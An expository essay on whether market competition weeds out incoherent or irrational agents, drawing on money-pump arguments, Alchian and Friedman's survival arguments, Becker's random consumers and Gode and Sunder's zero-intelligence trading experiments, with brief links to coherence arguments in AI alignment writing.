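# Does competition weed out irrational agents? Evidence from markets on selection for coherence

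## What it would mean for a market to select for coherence

Market selection is the process by which competition moves money from some traders and firms to others. Many economists argue that traders who misjudge what an asset is worth lose money to traders who judge better, and that badly run firms lose customers to well-run ones. After enough time, they conclude, those still in business will behave rationally, or at least prices will look as if everyone did. If they are right, it matters little that most people do not reason like the agents in an economics textbook.

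Some writers on artificial intelligence rely on a similar argument. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, names competition with incoherent rivals as one of three routes by which an AI system could become coherent, meaning roughly that all its choices fit one set of goals and beliefs. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, uses short-term prices in heavily traded markets as its main analogy for a machine whose errors no human could predict. Economists can check such claims against a long record of trades, prices and business failures. The question is whether real markets remove incoherent agents and, if something in a market does become more rational, whether it is the individual trader, the mix of traders who remain, or only the price.

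### Expected utility and coherence

Take a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, uses this bet to introduce expected utility theory, which extends the same arithmetic to decisions in general. Utilities, numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome, take the place of money. Credences, the agent's own degrees of belief, take the place of the objective chances, which people usually do not know. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

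EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(s) is the agent's credence in a state, and U(a, s) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. An agent who puts a utility of 6 on winning the £10 and −8 on losing the £4 gets an expected utility of −1 from the coin bet, and so turns it down if standing pat has a utility of 0. Nothing in the theory requires anyone to want money in proportion to its amount.

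An agent is coherent if its choices can all be described as maximizing one expected utility function, even if it never does the calculation. Bales distinguishes the claim that a system calculates expected utilities from the weaker claim that it acts as if it did, and only the weaker claim matters for prediction. Economists use the term "as-if rationality" similarly, to mean that a maximizing model predicts the behavior correctly, whatever process produces it.

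Mathematicians have proved that an agent acts as if it maximized expected utility when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when the same chance of some third option C dilutes both.
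- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, the agent prefers B to some gambles between A and C and prefers other such gambles to B.

Philosophers still argue over whether every rational person must satisfy all four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite value, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion as the main grounds for doubt. Coherence is therefore narrower than rationality in the everyday sense.

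### A money pump

The usual case for coherence is that incoherent agents lose things they value. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay 1 unit of money for the swap. It starts with A and 10 units. A dealer offers C in exchange for A and 1 unit, and the agent accepts. It then pays 1 unit to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A. It now holds A again but has only 7 units, 3 fewer than if it had refused every offer, and the dealer can start over. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of a university dean who sells a new professor three job contracts in rotation at $20 a swap, so that the professor loses $60 a round.

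This simple pump fails against an agent that knows all three offers in advance, because the agent can reason backward from the last one. At the last step, it would pay to swap B for A and finish with A and 7 units. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to A and 7 units, while refusing it leaves the agent with C and 9 units, which it prefers. So it buys C and stops, having paid 1 unit for something it likes better than what it had.

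Gustafsson answers by rearranging the offers. The agent holds A, and the dealer first offers to let it keep A and end the matter for a small payment. If it refuses, the dealer offers B. If it refuses B, the dealer offers C. The agent can foresee that it would take C over A at the end, and would therefore take B over C one step earlier. So its first choice is between paying to keep A and ending up with B. It prefers A to B even after the payment, so it pays, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

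Gustafsson also requires that the exploiter have no knowledge of the coming offers that the agent lacks. Losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. In markets, a large share of losses may come from such gaps in knowledge, so a trader's losses alone do not show that anyone has found a cycle in the trader's preferences.

Being safe from money pumps also doesn't establish that an agent is coherent. The cycle above violates transitivity, and each of the other axioms needs its own argument. For continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump. As Bales explains it, an agent that violates continuity will pay a fixed penny to avoid a risk no matter how small, which is odd but not a guaranteed loss. Bales also notes a dispute over whether any money-pump argument for completeness works when the agent is a machine.

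It is also hard to decide what an agent wants. Grace points out that a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home has gone in a circle, but no one thinks the airline has used him as a money pump, because he wanted the trip. Given enough freedom in describing an agent's wants, any behavior can be said to maximize something. Black (1986) faces the same problem in *Noise*, a paper on why financial markets are imperfect, when he allows that some people simply enjoy trading. Once that enjoyment enters the utility function, he writes, "it's hard to know where to stop." Anyone testing for coherence in a market has to assume something about what the traders want, and the natural assumption is that they want more money.

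### Four things economists call irrational

**Inconsistent choices** are failures of coherence in the strict sense. The best-known example is the Allais paradox. The figures used here come from Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires U($1 million) > 0.9 × U($5 million). The second requires 0.45 × U($5 million) > 0.5 × U($1 million). Doubling both sides gives 0.9 × U($5 million) > U($1 million), which contradicts the first inequality, so no utility function fits both preferences.

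**Inaccurate beliefs** can lose a trader money even when they are coherent. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if a certain candidate wins, and the true chance of a win is 30 percent. A trader who cares only about money believes the chance is 70 percent, so he values the ticket at 70 and the opposite ticket, which pays 100 if the candidate loses, at 30. These values are coherent because they add up to 100, so nobody can assemble a set of bets on this election that beats him in every outcome. But when he buys the first ticket for 60, he expects to gain 10 and on average loses 30. He will go broke if he keeps making bets like this.

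An agent can also have accurate beliefs and still make incoherent choices. People who make the Allais choices know the odds exactly, because the experimenter has told them, but their choices are inconsistent with maximizing expected utility. Evidence that markets take wealth from bad forecasters is therefore not necessarily evidence that they take wealth from incoherent agents, and much of the economics concerns forecasters. In *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990), the "irrational" investors maximize expected utility with the same utility function as the sophisticated ones. They differ only in misjudging next period's price.

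A **dominated action** does worse than some available alternative whatever the other players do. For example, a seller who has firm bids of 50 and 49 for the same share and takes the 49 has chosen a dominated action. A coherent agent never does this knowingly, because the better alternative has the higher expected utility whatever credences the agent assigns to the others' moves. Dominated play is therefore evidence of incoherence, provided that the agent understands the situation and cares about the payoffs. But an agent can be incoherent without choosing a dominated action. Neither of the two popular Allais choices is dominated on its own, and the trader with the losing election tickets doesn't choose a dominated action either.

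Economists mostly accuse firms, not individuals, of failing to maximize profit. Black's example is that firms kept paying regular dividends. He argues that under the American tax law of his day, shareholders would have kept more after tax if firms had bought back shares at irregular intervals instead. He concludes that investors must care about dividends directly. If so, the firms were failing to maximize wealth, but their owners were still coherent. Other cases look more like plain error. Arbital notes that a company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive whom many investors had thought a mistake for years. The mistake lasted because those investors had no way to profit by correcting it.

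### Fundamental value, arbitrage and noise traders

An asset's fundamental value is what it is worth given the payments its owner can expect. If a share will pay 5 a year forever and safe savings earn 5 percent, the share's fundamental value is 100, because 100 in savings would earn the same income. A mispricing is a gap between an asset's price and its fundamental value, or between the prices of equivalent assets.

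Arbitrage means buying an asset and selling an equivalent one at a higher price, to profit from the difference. Suppose two shares make exactly the same payments, but one trades at 100 and the other at 110. An arbitrageur buys the cheaper share and sells the other short, which means he borrows it, sells it and must return it later. He takes in 10 immediately, and the payments he receives on the share he bought cover those he owes on the share he borrowed. He keeps the 10 as profit if he can hold both positions for as long as he likes.

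A noise trader trades on a mistaken belief or an irrelevant signal as if it were information. For example, someone who buys a share because its price chart resembles one that came before a past rally is a noise trader if the chart's shape predicts nothing. De Long and colleagues recount the standard argument for ignoring noise traders, which Milton Friedman made in 1953 and Eugene Fama in 1965. It holds that arbitrageurs trade against noise traders, pushing prices back toward fundamental value and taking the noise traders' money until they disappear from the market.

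Black agrees that noise traders as a group lose money most of the time, but he also thinks markets need them. A person with real information about one company will hesitate to trade if the only willing partner also has real information, since one of the two must be making a mistake. Without noise traders, there would be very little trading in individual shares, and so few opportunities for anyone to lose money to better judges.

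### Where the rationality could be

The simplest possibility is that market experience changes individuals. A person who has paid for three pointless swaps may notice and stop. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out rough conditions for this. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to matter to it, and it must want to change its preferences and be able to. It is unknown how often real agents meet all these conditions.

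A population can become more rational even if none of its members learn anything. Suppose two traders start with 100 each, and one gains 10 percent a year while the other loses 10 percent. After ten years they hold about 259 and 35, so the better trader owns 88 percent of their joint wealth. The market selection hypothesis is the claim that wealth moves in this way toward traders with more accurate beliefs. In the model in *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011), when agents differ only in their beliefs about average growth, the one with the most accurate forecast comes to dominate the market. The same holds when every agent is overconfident, so the winner's beliefs can be wrong as long as everyone else's are less accurate.

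A third place to look for coherence is in prices, which can be right even when every trader is wrong. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) treats the price in a betting market as the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by the dollars each commits. Suppose the true chance of an event is 60 percent, and two traders with equal stakes put it at 80 and 40. The price is then 60, which is correct. If the more optimistic trader had three times as much money as the other, the price would be 70, even though neither trader's belief had changed. Aggregate rationality, meaning prices or allocations that match what rational traders would produce, can therefore depend on whether traders' errors happen to cancel out once weighted by their money.

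Defenders of efficient markets often claim no more than this. Rubinstein (2001), in *Rational Markets*, calls the assumption that all investors are rational an expository device that no one should take seriously. He defends the claim that prices are set as if all investors were rational. He also describes a weaker standard, the "minimally rational" market, in which prices may be wrong but no one can earn abnormal profits by trying to exploit them. Black's standard is looser in a different way. He would call a market efficient if price is within a factor of 2 of value, so the share worth 100 could trade at 190 and pass. He guesses that almost all markets meet this standard at least 90 percent of the time.

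A market can be immune to money pumps and still not act like one coherent agent. Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, a debate between two AI alignment researchers, describes two traders, Alice and Bob, who are offered two deals by an outsider. In the first, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. Together the deals would have left Alice 2 peppers richer and Bob no worse off. A single agent who wanted both goods would have taken this sure gain. Soares replies that smart traders would accept both deals and have Alice give Bob a pepper. Wentworth doubts that this describes existing markets, whose participants coordinate poorly, and Soares grants that many real systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps.

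## The view that survivors act as if they maximize

In the 1940s economists argued over whether businesspeople maximize profit. Textbook theory assumed that firms compare the cost of each extra unit with the revenue it would bring in, but managers often told researchers that they followed simpler habits, such as setting prices by average cost. The American economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman replied that the managers' reasoning might not matter. Firms that keep losing money close, so the survivors may behave much as the theory predicts even if none of them has ever used it.

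### Survival without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, begins by conceding to the critics that a manager who faces an uncertain future can't follow the instruction to maximize profit, because the ranges of possible outcomes for his options overlap. Suppose one investment earns 10 on average but could bring anything from −20 to 40, while another earns 6 on average and could bring anything from 2 to 10. Either might turn out more profitable. The manager can prefer one spread of outcomes to the other only if he has a way of ranking risks, and "maximize profit" doesn't supply one. Alchian takes this argument from the economist Gerhard Tintner.

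Expected utility theory ranks uncertain options, but Alchian considered the search for the right criterion unfinished. He objected that ranking options by their average alone ignores the uncertainty. Even the right criterion would not be enough, because people often cannot foresee the outcomes, and they cannot solve problems with so many variables even when a best answer exists.

So he sets intentions aside and looks at results. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasoning. To make a profit, a firm has to do better than its actual competitors, who may be far from perfect. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," Alchian writes. He compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs.

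In his main illustration, thousands of travelers leave Chicago by car, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that all the traffic will soon be on it, although the travelers don't know where the gas is. An onlooker might think the drivers who are still moving are wise. If the gas supply shifts to another road, some of the stranded drivers can start again, and the traffic pattern changes even though nobody has switched roads.

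The prediction works only if someone happened to take the right road. Alchian thinks people's choices will often vary enough for this to happen. If enough people bet at random at a racetrack, for example, somebody will pick the winners of all eight races.

### What long survival proves

Alchian argues that luck alone could keep some firms in business for generations, even though such long survival looks like skill. He uses an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is level again with the other player. According to Alchian, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing after ten years. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen games would still be going after a thousand years.

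The chance that a pair is still playing after *n* tosses is roughly √(2/(πn)). This gives about 80 pairs after ten years and 8 after a thousand, slightly fewer than Alchian's figures, but his point holds. Because the chance falls with the square root of *n*, playing a hundred times as long eliminates only nine tenths of the remaining pairs, and some families would stay ahead for a thousand years by luck alone.

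A company's survival for a hundred years is therefore not, by itself, evidence of good management. Alchian says we would first need to know how many companies started out and how large, risky and frequent their bets were. He even suggests that the economy might have fewer old firms than chance would produce.

Some of Alchian's admirers have applied his argument less carefully than he did. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) use it against behavioral economists, who study systematic errors in people's judgment. They suggest that conservatism and bureaucracy in profitable firms may keep biased employees in check, and that the persistence of these features is strong evidence that they do some good. They may be right about bureaucracy, but firms can survive by luck, like Borel's coin-tossers, which is a reason to ask for more evidence than persistence.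 A wasteful practice can also last because every competitor shares it.

### Imitation and the grasshopper

Alchian first assumes that managers have no foresight, to see how much selection can do without it. He then restores some in the form of imitation and trial and error. He doesn't believe that real managers act at random.

Managers who can't work out the best action copy what successful firms seem to have in common. Alchian explains conventional markups, standard accounting ratios and "proper" advertising budgets this way. Copying also spares managers from making decisions that others might later blame them for. Because people copy imperfectly, some innovate by accident, and others copy the innovations that turn out to be profitable. In Alchian's comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection.

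Alchian says that trial and error can lead firms to the maximum only if two conditions hold. A firm must be able to tell whether a trial succeeded, and it must be able to reach the best position by steps that are each an improvement. He illustrates the second condition with a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. By always crawling upward, it can reach the top of its own rock, but to reach the top of the mound it might first have to go down or jump. Similarly, a shop that adjusts its opening hours week by week may find the best hours for a shop of its kind without discovering that it would earn more as a warehouse.

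A changing environment makes it even harder for a firm to learn which actions work. If sales rise after a price cut while the whole economy is booming, the owner can't tell whether the cut helped. Alchian concludes that in such conditions the firm learns little more than whether it is still in business. Successful actions emerge instead from the economic system as a whole, which tests many firms at once.

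### Friedman's leaves and billiard players

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argues that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. On this view, if managers tell interviewers that they don't make the textbook calculations, that is not evidence against the textbook theory.

He asks the reader to suppose that each leaf on a tree is positioned as if it deliberately sought the most sunlight, knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any free spot. This hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, and less so if something shades that side. Leaves don't know physics, but they grow better where there is more sun, so the result is the same as if they had chosen their places.

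Similarly, an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the formulas for the best angles and could work them out instantly. Asked how he does it, he may say that he "just figures it out" and then rub a rabbit's foot. Friedman trusts the formulas because he believes a player who couldn't reach about the same result would not be an expert.

Firms are the next step. Friedman proposes that under a wide range of circumstances they behave as if they were rationally maximizing expected returns with full knowledge of costs and demand. The immediate cause of a firm's behavior can be anything, including habit or random chance. If it happens to produce the behavior that a well-informed maximizer would choose, the firm prospers and gains resources with which to expand. Otherwise the firm tends to lose resources, and it "can be kept in existence only by the addition of resources from outside."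 Friedman says that this process of natural selection helps to validate the maximizing hypothesis. (His argument that speculators who destabilize prices lose money is a separate one.)

The clause about outside resources is a large exception, because a rich owner, a government or a hopeful lender can keep a losing firm open for years. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey of the theory, point out that investors with mistaken expectations may fund firms that don't maximize. Such firms last as long as their investors do, so whether markets select among firms depends partly on whether they select among investors.

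In a footnote, Friedman accepts Alchian's point that nobody can deliberately maximize profit under uncertainty. He therefore speaks of "expected returns," which can mean either expected utility or expected money, though he thinks money is perhaps the better measure for firms. A shopkeeper who closes at noon because he would rather fish than be rich can be perfectly coherent, but he may still go out of business in a competitive trade. If Friedman's selection works on money, it favors people who want money and are good at getting it, and it puts coherent people with other goals at a disadvantage along with incoherent people.

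The leaves and the billiard player also reach their results differently. The leaves learn nothing, while the player has practiced for years and corrected his mistakes. *Rationalité et sélection naturelle en économie* (Lagueux, 1998) borrows two of Friedman's examples and separates natural selection in the strict sense from arguments that go by that name but involve purpose. Lagueux considers such arguments closer to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which organisms pass on what they acquire during their lives. To improve by practice as the billiard player does, firms need clear feedback, which Alchian thought they usually lack.

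### How much each of them claims

Economists often cite Alchian and Friedman together, but Alchian claims less. He says that competition favors the firms that do relatively well among those that exist. He allows that competition may push the survivors toward the best possible behavior, which no one can identify. But he warns that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms will converge on what perfect foresight would have recommended. In his account, the outcome depends on the actions that firms have actually tried.

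Friedman has no such reservation and uses selection to defend the model in which firms maximize. Blume and Easley describe a 1951 argument by Stephen Enke that could support this defense. Enke reasoned that where competition is intense, a firm must come very close to the optimum to earn the normal profit it needs to survive, so in the long run economists can predict as if every firm knew how to maximize. But this assumes that some firms come close to the optimum in the first place, because competition can't produce such a firm if there are none, however intense it is.

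Levallois (2009), in *One analogy can hide another*, argues that Alchian's reasoning owes more to physics than to biology. Alchian had worked on military planning at the RAND Corporation, where he came to see uncertainty as a basic obstacle to the textbook theory. Levallois traces the logic of Alchian's selection argument to statistical mechanics, which predicts the behavior of a gas without following each molecule. Alchian makes the comparison himself, remarking that atoms do not know the laws of nature. His predictions are likewise about the average features of a population of firms, and he says they need not hold for any particular firm.

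Vromen (2011), in *Allusions to Evolution*, reads Friedman's passage mainly as an attempt to restore confidence in the maximizing hypothesis when critics were attacking it. This seems the best reading. Friedman offers no theory of how selection among firms works. He gives economists a reason to keep using a model they already had, and he says that the model's long record of successful predictions is an even more important reason, though hard to document. The selection argument is therefore only as strong as the evidence that competition removes firms in the way he describes, and the passage cites no record of which firms fail. Vromen notes that some younger Chicago economists, among them Gordon Tullock and Gary Becker, nevertheless accepted the argument as valid and carried maximizing models into biology. Friedman had not urged biologists to adopt them.

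### Winter's conditions

Selection produces profit-maximizing behavior only under demanding conditions, which the economist Sidney Winter examined first in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) and later in work with Richard Nelson.

Selection works only if firms keep behaving in the same way. Friedman allows that a firm's behavior may come from chance. But if a firm draws its prices at random every year, a lucky draw makes it richer this year without making next year's prices any better. Competition then shifts money between firms without changing how they behave. The travelers from Chicago show selection at work only because each stays on the road he first picked. If they chose again at every town, knowing who found gas today would not help us predict where they would be tomorrow.

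For selection to work, profitable firms must also expand. Friedman says they acquire the resources to do so, but they may not use them that way. If two firms have equal shares of a market and both pay out all their profits to their owners, they can still have equal shares ten years later, even if one earns 10 percent a year on its capital and the other earns 2 percent.

If both firms reinvest everything, the better firm's share of their total capital rises from 50 percent to 95 percent in about 39 years. If it begins with only 1 percent, as a newcomer with a good idea might, reaching 95 percent takes about a century. Throughout this time, the behavior that earned the higher return has to keep earning it. If the two firms start equal and conditions turn against the better one after 15 years, its share will have reached only about three quarters. Winter's requirement of a fixed environment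 is therefore a strong one, since technology, laws and customers' tastes all change over such periods.

Even where these conditions hold, competition can only test behavior in situations that have actually arisen. For example, one bakery owner might work out the most profitable price every month from her costs and sales, while another charges £3 a loaf because his father did. As long as £3 happens to be the most profitable price, the two do equally well and both survive. If the price of flour then doubled, an economist who had inferred from their survival that both owners act as maximizers would expect both to reconsider their prices, but the second owner would still charge £3.

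This objection matters more for coherence than for profit, because coherence also covers choices among options an agent has not yet faced. The agent in the simple money pump started with A and lost money only once a dealer offered it C. If nobody in its market ever offers C, it will never make a bad trade, and competition will not reveal the cycle in its preferences. Survivors may therefore still have preferences that someone could exploit with a new kind of offer.

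### When maximizers fail to survive

Nelson and Winter built a model in which Friedman's conclusion holds in the long run. As Blume and Easley describe it, prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, so the same kind of firm is always the fittest. It grows fastest by reinvesting its earnings.

In a real economy, growing firms affect prices. Suppose that factories burning coal have lower costs than factories burning gas. As the coal factories expand, they bid up the price of coal until the gas factories have lower costs. Nelson and Winter recognized that the ranking of decision rules by profit may change with market conditions. Blume and Easley examined the consequences in a 2002 model where prices respond to the mix of firms. If the model economy settles down, only profit maximizers remain, but it may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient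 ones.

Another difficulty is that bad luck can ruin a firm that maximizes. Blume and Easley report a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms that maximize the expected present value of the dividends they pay. Hoarding cash without limit would defeat that aim, so such a firm pays out whatever it holds above some ceiling. Suppose that three bad years in a row would use up the cash it keeps, and that each year has a 1 in 5 chance of being bad. Such a run will eventually come, after about 155 years on average. A firm that kept more of its earnings would be more likely to last but would serve its owners less well. Dutta and Radner conclude that the rules with the best long-run chance of survival are not those that maximize expected profit.

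Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power may survive better by giving up some profit if this costs its maximizing rivals more. For example, suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. When each makes 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns 900 before fixed costs. Neither can earn more by changing its own output alone. If the first firm raises its output to 40, the price falls to 30, and it earns 800 while the other earns 600. With fixed costs of 700 each, the first firm still makes a profit of 100, but the second loses 100. The second firm's best response is to cut its output to 25, but it still loses 75.

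Schaffer calls such behavior "spiteful." It depends on the firm being large enough to move the price. A wheat farmer who grew too much would lower his own profit without lowering his rivals', so spiteful behavior is no objection to Enke's argument about highly competitive industries.

### Predicting only the direction of change

Alchian can accept much of this, because he thinks economists need only predict which way things will move. Suppose wages rise, and every manager truthfully tells an interviewer that he does not adjust his workforce in response. One factory uses 10 workers and 2 machines, and another makes the same output with 6 workers and 6 machines. If a worker and a machine each cost 10 a day, both factories have daily costs of 120. When the wage rises to 12, the first factory's costs rise to 140 and the second's to 132. The second is now more likely to survive and grow, so the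 average number of workers per machine in the industry falls, as the textbook theory predicts.

The reply works well for questions of this kind. The economist only has to assume that factories differ and that higher costs make survival less likely, not that either factory was run in the best possible way. But unlike the full maximizing model, the argument lets us infer very little about individual firms. In the example, neither factory has become more rational, and we can't tell from the result whether either manager's choices are coherent.

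It is also less secure when economists use the maximizing model to predict the size of a change. Alchian notes that confidence in the predicted effects of a tax or a minimum wage should depend on how close firms were to the optimum beforehand. A factory that had been wasteful for years might pay for a wage increase by cutting the waste, and keep all its workers.

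## The view that market rules produce rational outcomes whatever the traders are like

Alchian's prediction about wages required firms to differ and high costs to hold some of them back. In 1962 the American economist Gary Becker argued, without either condition, that consumers who choose at random, learn nothing and face no risk of elimination will still, on average, buy less of a good when its price rises. Other economists have since extended the idea from shoppers to traders, and argue that a well-designed market can achieve nearly all the possible gains from trade even when people bid at random. If they are right, an orderly market is not evidence that competition has made anyone in it rational.

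### Random shoppers

Becker makes this argument in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*. He counts any departure from consistent maximization as irrational, and he studies two extreme kinds of irrational household. An impulsive household chooses at random among the purchases it can afford. An inert household buys whatever it bought last time if it can still afford it.

Suppose each household has 100 to spend on tea and coffee, which both cost 1 a unit. Impulsive households split the money at random, so on average they buy 50 units of each. Then the price of tea doubles. To separate the effect of the new price from the effect of being poorer, economists imagine raising incomes until each household can afford the old average purchase again, which here takes 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150. A household can now buy at most 75 units of tea or 150 of coffee, so random choices average 37.5 units of tea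 and 75 of coffee. Tea purchases have fallen by a quarter, even though the households still choose at random.

Inert households cut back even more in this example. Suppose their old purchases were spread evenly over everything they could afford. Those that bought less than 50 units of tea carry on as before. The others can't. For example, a household that used to buy 80 units of tea and 20 of coffee would now need 180. If the households that have to change end up, on average, at the middle of the new range, average tea consumption falls from 50 to about 31.

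Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, gives a short general proof. Let a household spend a random fraction α of its income I on a good with price p. It buys αI/p units, so the average purchase is

x̄ = ᾱI/p

where ᾱ is the average of α. This falls as p rises, whatever the distribution of α, provided that the average fraction does not itself change with the price. It is also exactly what a consumer would buy who maximized a standard textbook utility function and always spent the share ᾱ on the good. The average household is thus a perfect as-if maximizer, even if no actual household resembles it.

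Becker treats Alchian's survival argument as a special case of his own, because a firm can't make losses forever, just as a household can't go on spending more than it has. He thought Alchian had shown that irrational firms face a budget, but not that surviving firms must act as if they maximized profit. He thought it was easy to find counterexamples to that second claim.

Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational." The obituary post *Gary Becker, RIP* (2014) cautions against reading too much into this line, because Becker shows that total purchases of a good fall when its price rises, but not that goods go to the people who want them most. A tea lover who chooses at random may come home with coffee while her neighbor, who hates tea, comes home with tea, and both would gain by swapping.

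Becker also does not explain where prices come from. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recalls the economist Israel Kirzner's objection that Becker had not escaped the assumption of rationality, because his consumers take prices as given. Answering Kirzner would require a model in which irrational people set the prices.

### Random bidders

In a continuous double auction, buyers can announce bids and sellers asking prices at any moment. Only the highest bid and the lowest ask count. When a bid meets or exceeds an ask, the two parties trade at whichever price came first. Many stock exchanges use close variants of this system.

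In laboratory markets, the experimenter privately tells each buyer what a unit is worth to her and each seller what a unit will cost him. A buyer who values a unit at 10 and pays 7 earns 3. The economist Vernon Smith found in 1962 that people trading this way soon reach the competitive price, at which buyers want as many units as sellers want to sell, although none of them knows that price.

Shyam Sunder ran such markets for a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. He writes in *The importance of structural rationality* that twelve students traded by keyboard in a market where theory predicted a price of $82 to $86, and their prices quickly settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote programs to trade for them. The programs had little in common with one another or with how the students had traded by hand, but their prices also settled in the predicted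 range, though with more volatility.

The students wanted to compete against their teacher, so Sunder and his colleague Dan Gode wrote a program too, which was one line long. A buyer bid a random number between 0 and the unit's value to him, and a seller asked a random number between his cost and $200. Twelve copies of this program captured about 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, the same as the students did when they traded themselves. Sunder and Gode assumed the result came from a bug and spent months looking for it.

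Gode and Sunder (1993) reported the formal experiment in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, and Ladley (2012) describes its design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Each market had twelve traders, and the experiment used five patterns of values and costs. Business students traded in some markets and programs in others. One kind of program picked its price at random from the whole numbers 1 to 200, even if the trade would lose money. The other kind also picked at random, but could not name a price that would cause it a loss.

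Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, which is traders' total gains as a share of the maximum possible. Markets of human traders and markets of programs with the no-loss rule both came close to 99 percent. Programs without the rule did worse, and their prices did not settle. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction, independent of the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

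### Why random bidding works so well

Suppose three buyers value a good at 10, 8 and 6, and three sellers have costs of 3, 5 and 7. The best outcome is for the buyers at 10 and 8 to trade with the sellers at 3 and 5, for a total gain of 18 − 8 = 10. The last buyer and seller should not trade, because the good is worth only 6 to the buyer and costs the seller 7.

Random traders might pair up differently. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 7, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 3, and the buyer at 6 with the seller at 5, nobody loses money and the total gain is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which is 90 percent of the maximum. If trading continues until no one can gain from another trade, every sequence of no-loss trades in this market yields either 9 or 10. Prices don't affect the total because they only divide each gain between buyer and seller.

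The efficiency here depends heavily on the numbers in the example. Traders without the no-loss rule who sold all three units would also gain 9 in total, because the one mistaken trade loses only 1. If the third seller's cost were 20 instead of 7, trading all three units would leave the group with a loss of 4. With the no-loss rule, that seller could never sell, and the worst outcome would be a gain of 6, with the two cheap units going to the buyers at 8 and 6. The rule matters most when some people's trades would cause large losses.

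The auction also favors the right buyers. Sunder explains this with a simplified market that has one unit for sale. Suppose the unit costs the seller nothing, one buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd of others value it at β, a number between 0 and 1. Everyone bids at random between 0 and their own value, and the highest bid wins. In a big enough crowd, somebody will bid almost β. The keenest buyer therefore wins only by bidding more than β, which happens with probability 1 − β. The expected gain is

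(1 − β) × 1 + β × β = 1 − β + β²

The expected gain is smallest when β is one half, where it equals 0.75. It is 0.91 when β is 0.1, because the wrong buyer seldom wins. It is also 0.91 when β is 0.9, because the wrong buyer usually wins but values the unit almost as much as the right buyer does.

Without a price system, when the unit goes to a random member of the crowd, efficiency can fall close to zero. Holding people to their bids and giving priority to higher ones raises the minimum to 75 percent in Sunder's analysis, and letting sellers compete with asks raises it to 81 percent. He also finds that traders need several rounds. If a double auction in this simple market ends after one round, expected efficiency is only 50 percent, because a willing buyer's bid is often below a willing seller's ask.

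Random traders can also reproduce quirks of human markets. Suppose the competitive price is 100 and a rule forbids prices above 110. Standard theory predicts no effect, but in laboratory markets such limits do affect trading. Gode and Sunder (2003) found in *Double Auction Dynamics* that random traders account for many, though not all, of these discrepancies between theory and experiment. A random seller who would have asked for anything up to 200 must now ask for 110 or less, which changes prices even though no trader has planned a response to the limit.

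### The no-loss rule as a kind of rationality

Gode and Sunder described their no-loss rule as a budget constraint that the market imposes on traders. Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat reject this description in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. A buyer who values a good at 10 may arrive with 50 in her pocket, and the market's organizers have no reason to stop her from bidding 30. They don't even know that she values the good at 10. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that to enforce the rule, organizers would have to question buyers about their values, search them for extra cash and confiscate it. The rule describes the traders' own behavior, since they know what the good is worth to them and turn down trades that would leave them worse off.

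This seems right, and it changes what we can conclude from the experiment. Much of the difference in results comes from how the two kinds of program differ, which is a difference in the traders. Paying 12 for something worth 10 is a dominated action, and Gode and Sunder's successful traders never do it. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, likewise places them somewhere between maximization and a total lack of intelligence.

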